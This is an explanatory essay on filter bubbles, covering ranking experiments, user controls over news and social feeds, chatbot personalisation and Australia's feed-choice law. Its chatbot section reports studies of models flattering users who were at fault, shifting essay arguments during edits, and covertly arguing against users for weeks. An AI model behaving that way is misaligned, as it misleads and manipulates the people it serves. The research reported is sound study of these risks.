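Munger's objection to the Facebook experiments also applies to these experiments, since they could not detect any effect of ranking on what people write. Munger thinks the influence of audiences on writers is by far the largest effect of social media. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls ranking a "selection environment" for messages and argues that it can seriously harm public debate even if its effects on individual readers are weak.

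Suppose that 10 per cent of posts on a site are angry before the site introduces engagement-based ranking. Writers notice that angry posts do well, and the share rises to 20 per cent. The ranking then favours these posts, so they make up 30 per cent of the algorithmic feed. An experiment that compares this feed with a chronological one will show a difference of 10 percentage points, but ranking has raised the share by 20, and a reader who switches to the chronological feed avoids only half of that increase.

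Politicians have an incentive to be angry. Members of Congress received far more engagement for attacking the other party than for describing what they had achieved in office, according to an analysis of millions of their posts described in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026). Milli and colleagues note that if people already write angrier tweets to get engagement, their comparison understates the effect of ranking, because the chronological timeline contains those tweets too. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not measure how writers adapt either, and expects its rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them.

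The claim that rewarding attacks makes politicians attack more often is so far more an argument than a finding. Attacks may do well because combative politicians attract combative followers, and they might also do well in a chronological feed. A platform could test the claim by reducing the reach of attack posts for a randomly chosen group of politicians, then checking after several months whether they wrote fewer attacks than the others. This would interfere with political speech and would be hard to justify near an election. A fairer test might give extra reach to some politicians' posts about their work and check whether they wrote more of those.

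## News readers given control or shown opposing views

Critics of filter bubbles usually propose either letting people steer what a service recommends or having the service add variety for them. Political news is a hard test of both remedies, because readers given control may use it to avoid opposing views, and readers shown opposing views they didn't ask for may become more committed to their own.

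### Sliders for political slant

In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested giving readers control on 102 Americans recruited online in late 2021. They used 40,000 articles from 41 news sources on 11 subjects, such as abortion, guns and taxes. Each article had a rating from the website AllSides, on a scale of −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative).

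Readers first answered questions about their politics and interests, and the system used the answers to choose their first articles. They then voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half of them could only vote, while the other half also had two sliders for each subject. One slider showed the average slant of the subject's articles among the 200 that the system currently ranked highest, and the other showed what share of the 200 were on that subject. Moving a slider changed the ranking immediately. The system took these readers to the sliders after every five articles, so nobody could overlook them.

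The ranking combined what the system had learned from a reader's votes with what the reader had declared:

score = 0.4 × learned taste + 0.6 × (subject match + slant match) / 2

Learned taste is the estimated probability that the reader will vote for the article, based on the words in articles they have already voted on. The two matches measure how well the article fits the reader's declared interests and politics. The political one, the slant match, is negative if the article and the reader are on opposite sides.

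Suppose a reader who has declared conservative views on taxes could see either a conservative or a liberal article about taxes. Both articles have a subject match of 0.6. The conservative article has a learned taste of 0.8 and a slant match of 0.5, while the liberal article has a learned taste of 0.4 and a slant match of −0.5. The reader then moves the slider to the liberal side, which swaps the two slant matches.

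| Score in the invented example | Conservative article | Liberal article |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| After the reader moves the slider | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| After many votes for conservative articles and against liberal ones | 0.41 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the reader's votes have changed the learned tastes to 0.95 and 0.15, and the conservative article ranks first again. So votes can outweigh the slider, but only if they are very lopsided, because the formula gives them less weight than the slider.

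Liu, Shivaram and colleagues measured how extreme each reader's top 200 articles were by averaging the articles' distance from 0, in either direction, on the AllSides scale. The table shows how this average changed during the session, with readers grouped by how extreme their first recommendations were.

| Starting point | Change with votes only | Change with votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | −0.12 | +0.15 |
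| Middle third | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| Most extreme third | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Everyone | −0.08 | −0.20 |

Most readers who started with fairly extreme news used the sliders to move towards the centre, while similar readers without sliders hardly moved. Readers with sliders who started nearest the centre moved outwards by 0.15. That change could be chance, but the gap between them and the readers without sliders was statistically significant.

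Some of the movement towards the centre may have come from Republicans correcting the system's wrong guess about their views rather than looking for balance. The participants included 47 Republicans and 35 Democrats, yet the first recommendations leaned liberal overall, because the system had inferred people's politics from statements such as "Gun laws should be stricter than they are today".

The recommended articles also became less politically diverse in both groups. The researchers measured diversity with entropy, as Holtz's team did for podcasts, but scaled it so that an even mix of the five ratings scores 1 and a feed with only one rating scores 0. The score fell by 0.16 with votes alone and by 0.17 with sliders. News can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. For example, an even mix of all five ratings has an extremeness of 1.2 and a diversity of 1, while a feed of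 only mildly liberal articles has an extremeness of 1 and a diversity of 0. A reader who switched from the first to the second would get milder news but no conservative articles.

The loss of diversity is the more reliable finding. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues give a stricter threshold for significance because they ran four tests on each measure, one for everyone and one for each third. The overall drop in diversity meets that threshold both with and without sliders, but the only change in extremeness that meets it is the fall in the middle third with sliders. Each third contained only about 17 people with sliders and 17 without. The session was far shorter than ordinary use, and the researchers did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

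Readers were poor judges of how narrow their news had been. Both those with sliders and those without agreed that they had seen diverse political views. The researchers then showed the readers without sliders a chart of the slant of the articles they had seen, and their agreement dropped substantially. This suggests that a simple chart can make people aware of how narrow their news is. The sliders raised this awareness less, though readers who had them felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work. They also enjoyed the system less, perhaps because it took more effort to use.

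### Feeds made to order

A language model lets people describe a whole feed in their own words, while sliders only let them adjust settings that a designer has thought of. Researchers at Princeton built a tool that does this for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. In *What happens when social media users take back control?*, Schwarz (2026) gives the example of a request for funny posts about dogs, news of Arsenal football club, and nothing distressing or political.

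In *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's description into a list of sources and a set of instructions, which the user can edit. The tool collects posts from those sources, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the instructions. The tool removes posts that score 0 and orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using weights the user has chosen. It ignores what the user clicks on, so the feed depends only on the preferences the user has stated.

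Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. When other people checked a sample of posts against the feeds' instructions, they judged 70 per cent relevant and thought 7 per cent should not have been there. Some participants saw a wider range of sources. One got articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow, and another found accounts they would never have come across otherwise. Some felt freer to like or reply to a post because they no longer had to worry about getting more of the same.

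Fifteen of the 36 feeds included an instruction to remove or reduce some kind of content. One participant wanted no news, politics or polarising content. Another asked for neutral sources but added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". Such filtering is very close to Sunstein's Daily Me, and at least one participant was uneasy about it. They thought their existing feeds were echo chambers, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Writing down a preference may make people think about it more than clicking does, though the study cannot show whether this changes what they ask for.

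Controlling a feed also took work. Four participants put a lot of effort into improving theirs and thought it was worth it. Five made a few edits and stopped. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either gave up on it or built a different one. All 15 already used Bluesky and all but one were academics, so the general public would probably be less patient. El Malki and colleagues suggest combining written instructions with signals from behaviour, partly because people often find it easier to recognise what they like than to describe it.

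### When an instruction and a click disagree

Meta has taken the combined approach. On 13 October 2026, it announced that Facebook users could tell the system in plain language what they wanted to see. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the controls cover both the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. People can add or remove topics, and when they mark a post as interesting or not, Facebook may ask them why. Instagram already let users edit the list of topics it had inferred from their activity. When Instagram extended this to the main feed, Social Media Today called the update significant but predicted that people wouldn't use it.

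Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines users' written instructions with the signals it already uses, such as their past behaviour. Trattner asks what happens when the two conflict. For example, you might spend two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend is having tests for it, then lose interest when the results are reassuring. Your feed may keep returning to the illness. You can tell it to stop, but if you later finish one video on the subject, the system could start recommending more.

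The slider formula shows how this can happen. If a service adds instructions and behaviour together, one will eventually outweigh the other, and the service's choice of weights determines how soon. In Kleinberg's terms, the reflective self writes the instruction and the impulsive self can gradually weaken it. On Threads, another Meta network, people can post a request that begins "Dear Algo". Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes an explanation that engaging with a lot of the requested content should train the main algorithm to keep showing it. A request can therefore become a lasting preference, depending on the user's later behaviour. People who repost someone else's request ask for the same change, so a group of friends could easily end up with the same filter.

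A user's behaviour should sometimes override their instructions, since people's interests change and they may forget an instruction they gave a year ago. Trattner distinguishes between kinds of request. If a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month, even if they read an article about it. A request to see less of something can adapt to later behaviour, provided the service explains this. Trattner also wants services to tell users what will replace the content they removed, and to keep the accounts they have chosen to follow. An auditor could test such promises by excluding a topic and checking whether it comes back early.

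Another way to reduce the conflict is to let people decide which behaviour counts. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, made a mock-up of TikTok with a setting for whether recommendations should rely more on recent or long-term behaviour, and sliders for the weight of different kinds of data, such as searches or friends' activity. The 19 people who tried it said such features would help them understand and influence their recommendations. But it was only a demonstration, so the study can't show how many people would change the settings of a real app, or what they would see if they did.

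These controls largely answer the objection about autonomy, because readers make the decisions themselves. They do much less to address Sunstein's concern about citizens. A person who asks for no politics and gets none may still miss an election. Controls also don't help people who never open the settings, as Trattner points out, so a service still has to choose a good default.

### Who wants to hear the other side?

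Adding variety by default would reach everybody, but people react to it differently. In 2010, Sean Munson and Paul Resnick varied how many items in a list of political opinion pieces supported a reader's views and asked readers how satisfied they were. As Liu, Shivaram and colleagues report, readers were dissatisfied with lists that went against their views. Some were more satisfied when most of the items supported their views, and others were not. Munson and Resnick called people "challenge-averse" if they preferred agreement and "diversity-seeking" if they wanted some opposition.

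They also tried to make opposing items easier to accept by highlighting the agreeable ones in the same list, but this did not make challenge-averse readers more satisfied overall. A later experiment by Munson, Resnick and Lee used a browser widget that showed people the political lean of their own reading. It led to somewhat more diverse reading, though liberals and conservatives responded differently. Garrett and Resnick propose making useful or intriguing opposing articles more accessible, and designing sites that bring out the benefits of diversity. This is gentler than inserting opposing articles at random, but somebody has to find good ones.

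Showing people opposing views might make them more hostile or more extreme, which is a more serious worry than a company losing dissatisfied readers. In an experiment published in 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, the opposite of what Sunstein's remedy was meant to achieve. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but not by a statistically significant amount.

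*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this with Levy's Facebook experiment, in which offering people opposing news outlets slightly reduced their hostility. Bail's participants instead got messages from politicians, commentators and others with strong opinions, which may be more combative than a newspaper's reports. This would fit Piccardi's finding that hostile posts on X made people colder towards the other party. Levy's participants were also free to refuse or drop the outlets, while Bail's had a financial reason to keep following an account they might have disliked. Finally, Levy measured feelings towards opponents while Bail measured views on policy, and either can change without the other.

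### Slanted and balanced news in two countries

In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared slanted and balanced recommendations directly. They point out that Meta's researchers changed many things at once when they switched off Facebook's algorithm. If the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content as well as a different political mix, the effects of the two changes could have cancelled out, so a test of the filter bubble should vary only the political mix.

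The researchers collected 10,801 American and 5,157 German news articles about migration, from mainstream outlets and from alternative sites on the left and right. In each country, they asked a sample of people to rate some of the articles and state their political position. They then trained a recommender on the ratings to predict what people of different political positions would like. In the main experiments, 1,306 Americans and 1,786 Germans used a version that favoured their own politics, a politically balanced version or a random selection of articles.

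The researchers measured ideological polarisation, which concerns people's positions on issues, separately from affective polarisation. The slanted version made moderates more ideologically polarised in both countries but did not measurably change affective polarisation. In Germany, the balanced version reduced affective polarisation among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views.

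This is some of the better evidence that slanted recommendations can change what people think, because the comparison isolates the slant and the result appeared in two quite different countries. However, the effect was limited to moderates, which the researchers had not predicted. They had asked in advance only whether political extremity would make a difference, not in which direction. The finding about balanced news is less secure because it appeared only in Germany. Both experiments also covered a single subject on which many people have strong feelings.

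The result for moderates may differ from that of the YouTube experiments, in which slanted recommendations hardly changed opinions, because the studies made different comparisons. The YouTube experiments compared a slanted list with a balanced one, while Ludwig and colleagues compared their slanted recommender with random news.

Moderates may change more than extreme readers because they have more room to. Ludwig and colleagues describe earlier research in which people could customise their news. Moderates then saw much less opposing news, while extreme participants saw only slightly less because they had seen little to begin with. In the slider experiment, too, only the readers who started nearest the centre moved away from it. A service concerned about filter bubbles might therefore pay attention to its moderate readers, although the most one-sided users are usually the concern.

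The German result also poses a problem for services that want to add variety. If balanced news makes people with extreme views more hostile, a service could show them less of it, but then the people with the most one-sided news would see the fewest opposing views, as in a filter bubble. It might be better for the service to change how it presents the other side, rather than how often, for instance by moving hostile posts down, as Piccardi's team did on X.

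### Different democracies, different kinds of diversity

The legal scholar Natali Helberger argues that the right kind of diversity in news recommendations depends on what we think democracy requires of citizens. In a liberal view, people should be free to pursue their own interests, so a recommender should help each reader find what matters to them. In a participatory view, citizens should take an active part in public life, so readers need political news that represents the range of opinion in their society. In a deliberative view, citizens should weigh competing arguments before they decide, so a recommender should show different views together and present each fairly.

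Suppose that 60 per cent of a city's residents want a new airport runway, 30 per cent oppose it and 10 per cent want to close the airport. A liberal recommender could leave out the subject for a reader who doesn't care about it. A participatory one might recommend six articles in favour, three against and one for closure, to reflect opinion in the city. A deliberative one would give the three positions roughly equal space. Readers would then see more arguments for closure, but they might conclude that a third of their neighbours wanted to close the airport.

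Using a measure of diversity can mean favouring one of these views. If we score the runway articles by the scaled entropy used in the slider study, an equal split gets 1 and the proportional mix gets 0.82. A researcher who treated a higher score as better would favour the deliberative design, perhaps without noticing. They would also count a reader's decision to skip the subject as no diversity, although a liberal might see nothing wrong with that decision.

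A study led by William Brady tested different ways of ranking posts on Bluesky during the eight weeks around the 2024 American presidential election (Northwestern University, 2026). It compared an engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" ranking, designed to vary how extreme the posts were. The engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content and made users worse at judging what other people considered normal. With the diversified ranking, people saw less contentious content and still had a positive experience.

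The chronological feed had the same two advantages, so much of the benefit may have come from no longer ranking by engagement. The diversified ranking is also closest to the participatory view, because it varies how extreme the opinions are, and a feed can contain mild and fierce posts that all come from one side. A newspaper or public broadcaster that wanted its readers to hear opposing arguments would need a different ranking and a different test, one that checked whether readers could explain their opponents' case better afterwards.

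Editors have always made such decisions when laying out a front page, so the charge of paternalism has less force against a newspaper than against a social media company. Readers know that a paper has editors, and they can buy a different one. They have more reason to complain if a paper promises to recommend articles "for you" but pursues an undisclosed aim. The paper could avoid this by stating the aim and letting readers opt out, though those who wanted to avoid opposing views would presumably be among the first to do so.

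## Chatbots that adapt to their user

Unlike a recommender system, which chooses among items made by others, a chatbot writes its own answer. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, by Kirsten, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, contrasts search engines, which return a ranked list of pages, with generative search, which combines material from the web into a single response.

A chatbot can adapt the order and tone of its answer to the user. Suppose a tenant and a landlord each ask whether their city should cap rents. A chatbot that knew who they were could open the tenant's answer with families who avoided eviction and mention the effect on new building near the end. It could reverse that order for the landlord and use a more businesslike tone, and every sentence in both answers could be true. A page of search results would have shown both users at least the headlines of articles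 they did not open, but the chatbot gives each of them one text and nothing to compare it with. If neither asked for the tailoring, the situation has all three features of Pariser's filter bubble, since each user is alone with the answer, cannot see what it leaves out and did not choose the filter.

### How a chatbot learns about its user

Memory systems, user profiles and data from other services change what a chatbot's model reads, not the model itself. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, divides memory systems into three steps: extracting short notes from a conversation, finding the notes relevant to a new question, and inserting them into the text the model reads before answering. A profile is a similar summary of a person's whole history. Some companies add data from elsewhere. Google's Gemini can use a person's web searches, and the Meta AI app uses their activity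 on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025).

Developers show people pairs of a chatbot's answers, ask which is better, and train the model to write more like the preferred ones. This usually adapts the model to its raters in general rather than to any one user. But if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to agree too readily or to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy.

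Ratings seem to only weakly encourage chatbots to agree with their users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of ratings. In one, paid workers picking the more helpful answer chose the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. In another, with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Votes cast by ordinary users of a public website were a worrying exception. When a user had made an invalid moral claim, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The researchers worked at Meta, which trains such models, but they published their code.

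### One-sided questions

An early experiment examined what people ask rather than what information the model has about them. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a subject, such as student debt or universal health care, and then write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used one of two GPT-4 chatbots, with or without references. All three tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents about each subject.

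The researchers counted how many of each person's questions leaned towards the view they already held, and subtracted those that leaned the other way. The difference was 1.5 per cent of questions with the search engine, and 15 and 16 per cent with the chatbots. People asked only three or four questions each, so the difference with the chatbots comes to about half a question per person.

People's stated attitudes did not change significantly, and their essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when they read one article for their side and one against, chatbot users agreed with the article on their side about 1.8 points more on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points more for people who had used the search engine. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made their questions even more one-sided.

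The chatbots in the first experiment were neutral and had no user profiles, so the one-sidedness came from the users, as in the narrow search effect. People may reveal more of their opinions in a conversation than in a search box.

### Does a memory make the model agree?

To test this, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one, producing about 90 messages each. They then took ten quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Five models gave advice on each quarrel, with and without a student's chat history. The table shows how often the advice failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and how many percentage points the chat history added to that rate.

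| Model | No history | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile caused this more than the facts in it did. If so, a company might remove much of the problem by rewording one instruction. Some of the increase in agreement was also unrelated to the user, since unrelated conversations raised agreement by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. All five models are now more than a year old, and the result for GPT 5.1 suggests that the problem can be avoided.

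The same study also tested more directly for a political filter bubble. Two of the models each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as abortion and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics. A student's history made no significant difference on average. But when the model could guess the student's politics correctly, the match rose by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, even though nobody had asked for a political slant. This is an early result from 38 students, but it is the pattern Pariser feared, which the audits of Google did not find.

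A chatbot may need very little information about its user to adapt to them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared models' personalised and unpersonalised responses to a user's opinions in debates. On average, the personalised response was more open to the user's opinion 70.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For the one model the researchers examined closely, a list of demographic facts had nearly as strong an effect as a full personal profile. Four other models showed no significant change when the user expressed agreement.

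A chatbot may be right to agree with its user, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and sent them to 14 models. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Including conversations with an invented user also raised it, even when the message came from a different user, so part of the effect may come from the presence of any personal material.

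Seven points is far less than 45, but the studies measured different things. Jain's cases were all personal quarrels in which the user was at fault, while Bhattacharjee's messages also covered facts, the user's own work and the nature of AI. The 7 points are also an average over 14 models. The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but its size depends heavily on the model and on how the company presents the user's profile to it.

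### What agreement does to people's judgement

People who talk to an agreeable chatbot do not necessarily become more extreme. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a large study in which people discussed contested policies with an AI that had one of four personas, some of them flattering. The persona did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions, but those who talked to an objective persona were more likely to lose confidence in their view than those who talked to the ordinary model.

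In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that an AI could strengthen their views. The main harm of an agreeable chatbot may therefore be that its users don't develop doubts they otherwise would have. An experiment that measures only whether people become more extreme would miss this, because people who stay as sure as before would seem unaffected.

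Tailoring also does not seem to make a chatbot much better at changing minds. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that messages customised for each person persuaded them more than a single generic message did.

These encounters were short, and people worry more about a chatbot that persuades them gradually. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

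Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have such conversations.

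The 21 points may not last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to a persuasive AI was 12.9 points immediately afterwards but only 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again. The 1 point also applies only to a subject that may not come up often. A chatbot has more chances to influence what somebody thinks about their job or their marriage, which they might discuss with it every evening. The covert chatbot argued against its users, so the experiment did not measure the effect of years of agreement.

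### Personalisation within limits

Many of these risks were foreseeable. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed three tiers of control before the best-known chatbots had personalised their answers on a large scale. Governments or international bodies would set restrictions that nobody could switch off, the company would add its own restrictions and requirements, and each user could adjust the chatbot within those limits. For example, a state might forbid help with building weapons, a company might also rule out insults, and a user might then ask for short answers in informal English.

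Kirk and colleagues say users could personalise a chatbot's style (such as length and formality), its knowledge (what it remembers about them) and its values (so that answers reflect their ideology). They expect benefits, including more control for users and better service for groups that developers overlook, but also dependence, profiling and the reinforcement of people's biases. They argue for personalising anyway because models already reflect somebody's preferences. For example, about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent of the data in one well-known set of ratings.

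Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model should learn each user's preferences on style, tolerance of risk and political values, while safety rules stay the same for everyone. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, a model trained on the combined ratings will be direct with everybody. The problem grows with each further preference. If people also split 60 to 40 on formality and on detail, and the three preferences are unrelated, a model that follows the majority on each will suit only 22 per cent of people on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

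The argument for adapting chatbots to their users is convincing for style. A nurse and a patient can get the same facts about a drug in different words, and neither loses anything. The argument is weaker for values, because a model that learns someone's politics may also learn which facts they would rather not hear. Gârbacea considers filter bubbles a real but manageable risk.

It may also be hard to allow one kind of personalisation without another. A user who lets a chatbot remember their age and job has agreed to personalised knowledge, but in the debate experiment, demographic facts alone made a model more receptive to the user's opinions. Kirk's distinctions are still useful as a list of things to test. For example, a company could check whether switching on memory changes only the information the model has about a person or also the side it takes.

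Some evidence suggests that second-tier limits can work. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten videos that a real person had watched and asked them to reorder YouTube's next 30 suggestions. When the only instruction was to personalise, the political range of the top suggestions narrowed, and two of the models moved extreme or conspiratorial videos up for people who had watched such material before. Adding a few instructions to broaden the range and demote those videos greatly reduced the problem in all three models. The new order matched people's viewing less closely than pure personalisation did, but still more closely than YouTube's own order. No viewers saw these lists, though, and it was difficult to decide what counted as extreme. Human reviewers disagreed with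 38 per cent of the flags made by the researchers' classifier.

### The same answer for everybody

Unpersonalised chatbots carry a different risk, because a billion people consult the same adviser. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could fix a false belief in a whole population. If a model learns from what users tell it, a user who later asks its opinion may take the answer as independent confirmation, although it already reflects her own view. She then counts her own evidence twice, and the model learns from her increased confidence.

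In their mathematical model, the outcome depends on whether

number of users × model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the model

is greater than 1. Trust of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and trust of 1 means giving it as much weight as one's own. The product measures how much confidence comes back each time beliefs travel from the users to the model and back again. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, it is exactly 1. At or below that level, new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. Above it, the echo grows faster than the evidence, and the group becomes certain of something false.

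Qiu and colleagues point out that trust may shrink as a group grows, so even a billion users might not be enough to pass the threshold. A poll of five million strangers can sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The users in their analysis also never speak to one another or suspect that the chatbot is repeating their own views.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with a language model and let them consult an "authority" that knew only what the 100 believed. On one topic, opinions started in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, the range of ideas in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. The change in range is weak evidence about beliefs, because a new version may attract different users or different tasks.

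Experiments on writing provide firmer evidence of sameness. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. This increase is relative, so 20 neutral essays in every 100 would become about 34. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were just as satisfied with them. Light users wrote much like people without a chatbot.

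Participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion may have used it most. A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and had three models edit them. The students' own revisions had changed their essays slightly and in various directions, but the models' edits were larger and all moved the essays towards support for the cars. Even when asked to correct the grammar, a model could alter the argument. One student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, and the model changed this to say that they did.

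### How both worries can be right

A chatbot can take each user's side and still make people more alike, because opinions vary in the arguments behind them as well as in the side they support. Suppose that 100 people would come up with 40 different arguments about capping rents on their own. A chatbot then gives the 50 supporters the same three arguments in favour and the 50 opponents the same three against. The two sides are as far apart as before, and each person hears less from the other side, but only six arguments remain.

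Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the model knows about the user. In Jain's study, students got explanations closer to their own politics only when the model had guessed those politics correctly. In Abdulhai's, writers used a chatbot for just one essay, so it knew little about them, and heavy users often ended up taking no position. A chatbot might flatter someone about a quarrel they have described at length, but give the same person a standard answer on a subject they have never mentioned.

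Personalisation therefore does not solve the problem of sameness. Qiu and colleagues argue that it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, since a single user and a model can also repeat each other's beliefs until both seem certain. A shared model does not have to be bland, since a company can instruct it to cover several perspectives, as Leung and Urminsky did.

A company could test for both problems by asking its chatbot the same hundred questions from accounts with different histories. If the chatbot's position on a question changes with the account, it is adapting its opinions to the user. If its answers across all the accounts draw on only a handful of arguments, it is also making its users more alike.

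## Australia and the United States: letting users switch personalisation off

Most of the remedies so far depend on a company or research team choosing to try them. A government can instead require companies to let people turn personalisation off. Australia's Parliament voted for this on 25 November 2026 by passing the Digital Duty of Care Act. American senators first proposed a similar rule in 2019.

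### From a campaign about consent to an Act

The Australian proposal came from Teach Us Consent, a group founded by Chanel Contos, which was concerned about feeds that recommended misogynistic and harmful content rather than about one-sided news. Its campaign, Fix Our Feeds, sent an open letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in December 2025, and more than 15,000 Australians pledged support, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). The campaign wanted everyone to have a chronological feed unless they asked for recommendations. Any separate "discover" feed would show what was popular overall, regardless of the user's past behaviour.

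The idea reached Parliament on 1 April 2026, when the Greens, a minor party, introduced a bill to make algorithmic feeds opt-in (*Greens to take on big tech as Government's social media ban fails*, 2026). The Labor government published its own draft on 8 September. Under its plan, called "My Feed, My Way", platforms would ask people which feed they wanted. The government described this as neither opt-in nor opt-out, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

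Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives but not in the Senate, so it needed the Greens' votes. In return, it agreed to higher fines. It also agreed to let users sue companies for damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43.

### What users must be offered

Albanese and Wells, in *My feed, My Way*, promised that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, either one with personalised recommendations or one showing the friends and creators they follow. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said the choice was for people over 16 (Australia already bars younger children from social media accounts). Fortune (2026) reported that the government promised "genuine and enduring choice" when it announced the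 plan. The new rule is meant to stop apps from going back to recommendations the next time the user opens them, as many apps with a tab for followed accounts now do.

The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), said only that the minister "may" order particular services to provide particular "user empowerment tools", and did not contain the feed choice itself. The Act is similar, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Parliament gave the minister the power to require a switch, and the government is still consulting on the rules.

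| | What the government has promised or the Act provides |
|---|---|
| The choice | Personalised recommendations, or only the accounts the user follows |
| If the user ignores the notification | Left to the minister's rules |
| How long the choice lasts | "Enduring", with no stated period |
| Order of posts in the followed feed | Left open |
| Services that must offer it | Those the minister names |
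| Start | The wider duty begins after 12 months, in late 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

Under the draft, a company that failed to provide a required tool would breach the wider duty, so the same penalties would apply. The percentage sets the maximum penalty for any company with a turnover above A$2.184 billion, and a court decides the amount.

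How many people keep a personalised feed depends largely on what happens to those who ignore the notification. Suppose that out of 100 users, 20 choose the followed feed, 30 choose recommendations and 50 close the message without answering. Then 80 people will have a personalised feed if those 50 keep theirs, but only 30 will if the 50 get the followed feed. Contos's group considers the law consistent with its opt-in approach, but that is true only if people who don't answer get the followed feed.

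The order of posts matters too. A platform could offer a feed of followed accounts but still rank it by engagement, and in Milli's study engagement ranking favoured angry and partisan tweets. A user who switched to that feed could still see much of what they wanted to avoid.

### Does a narrow feed count as harm?

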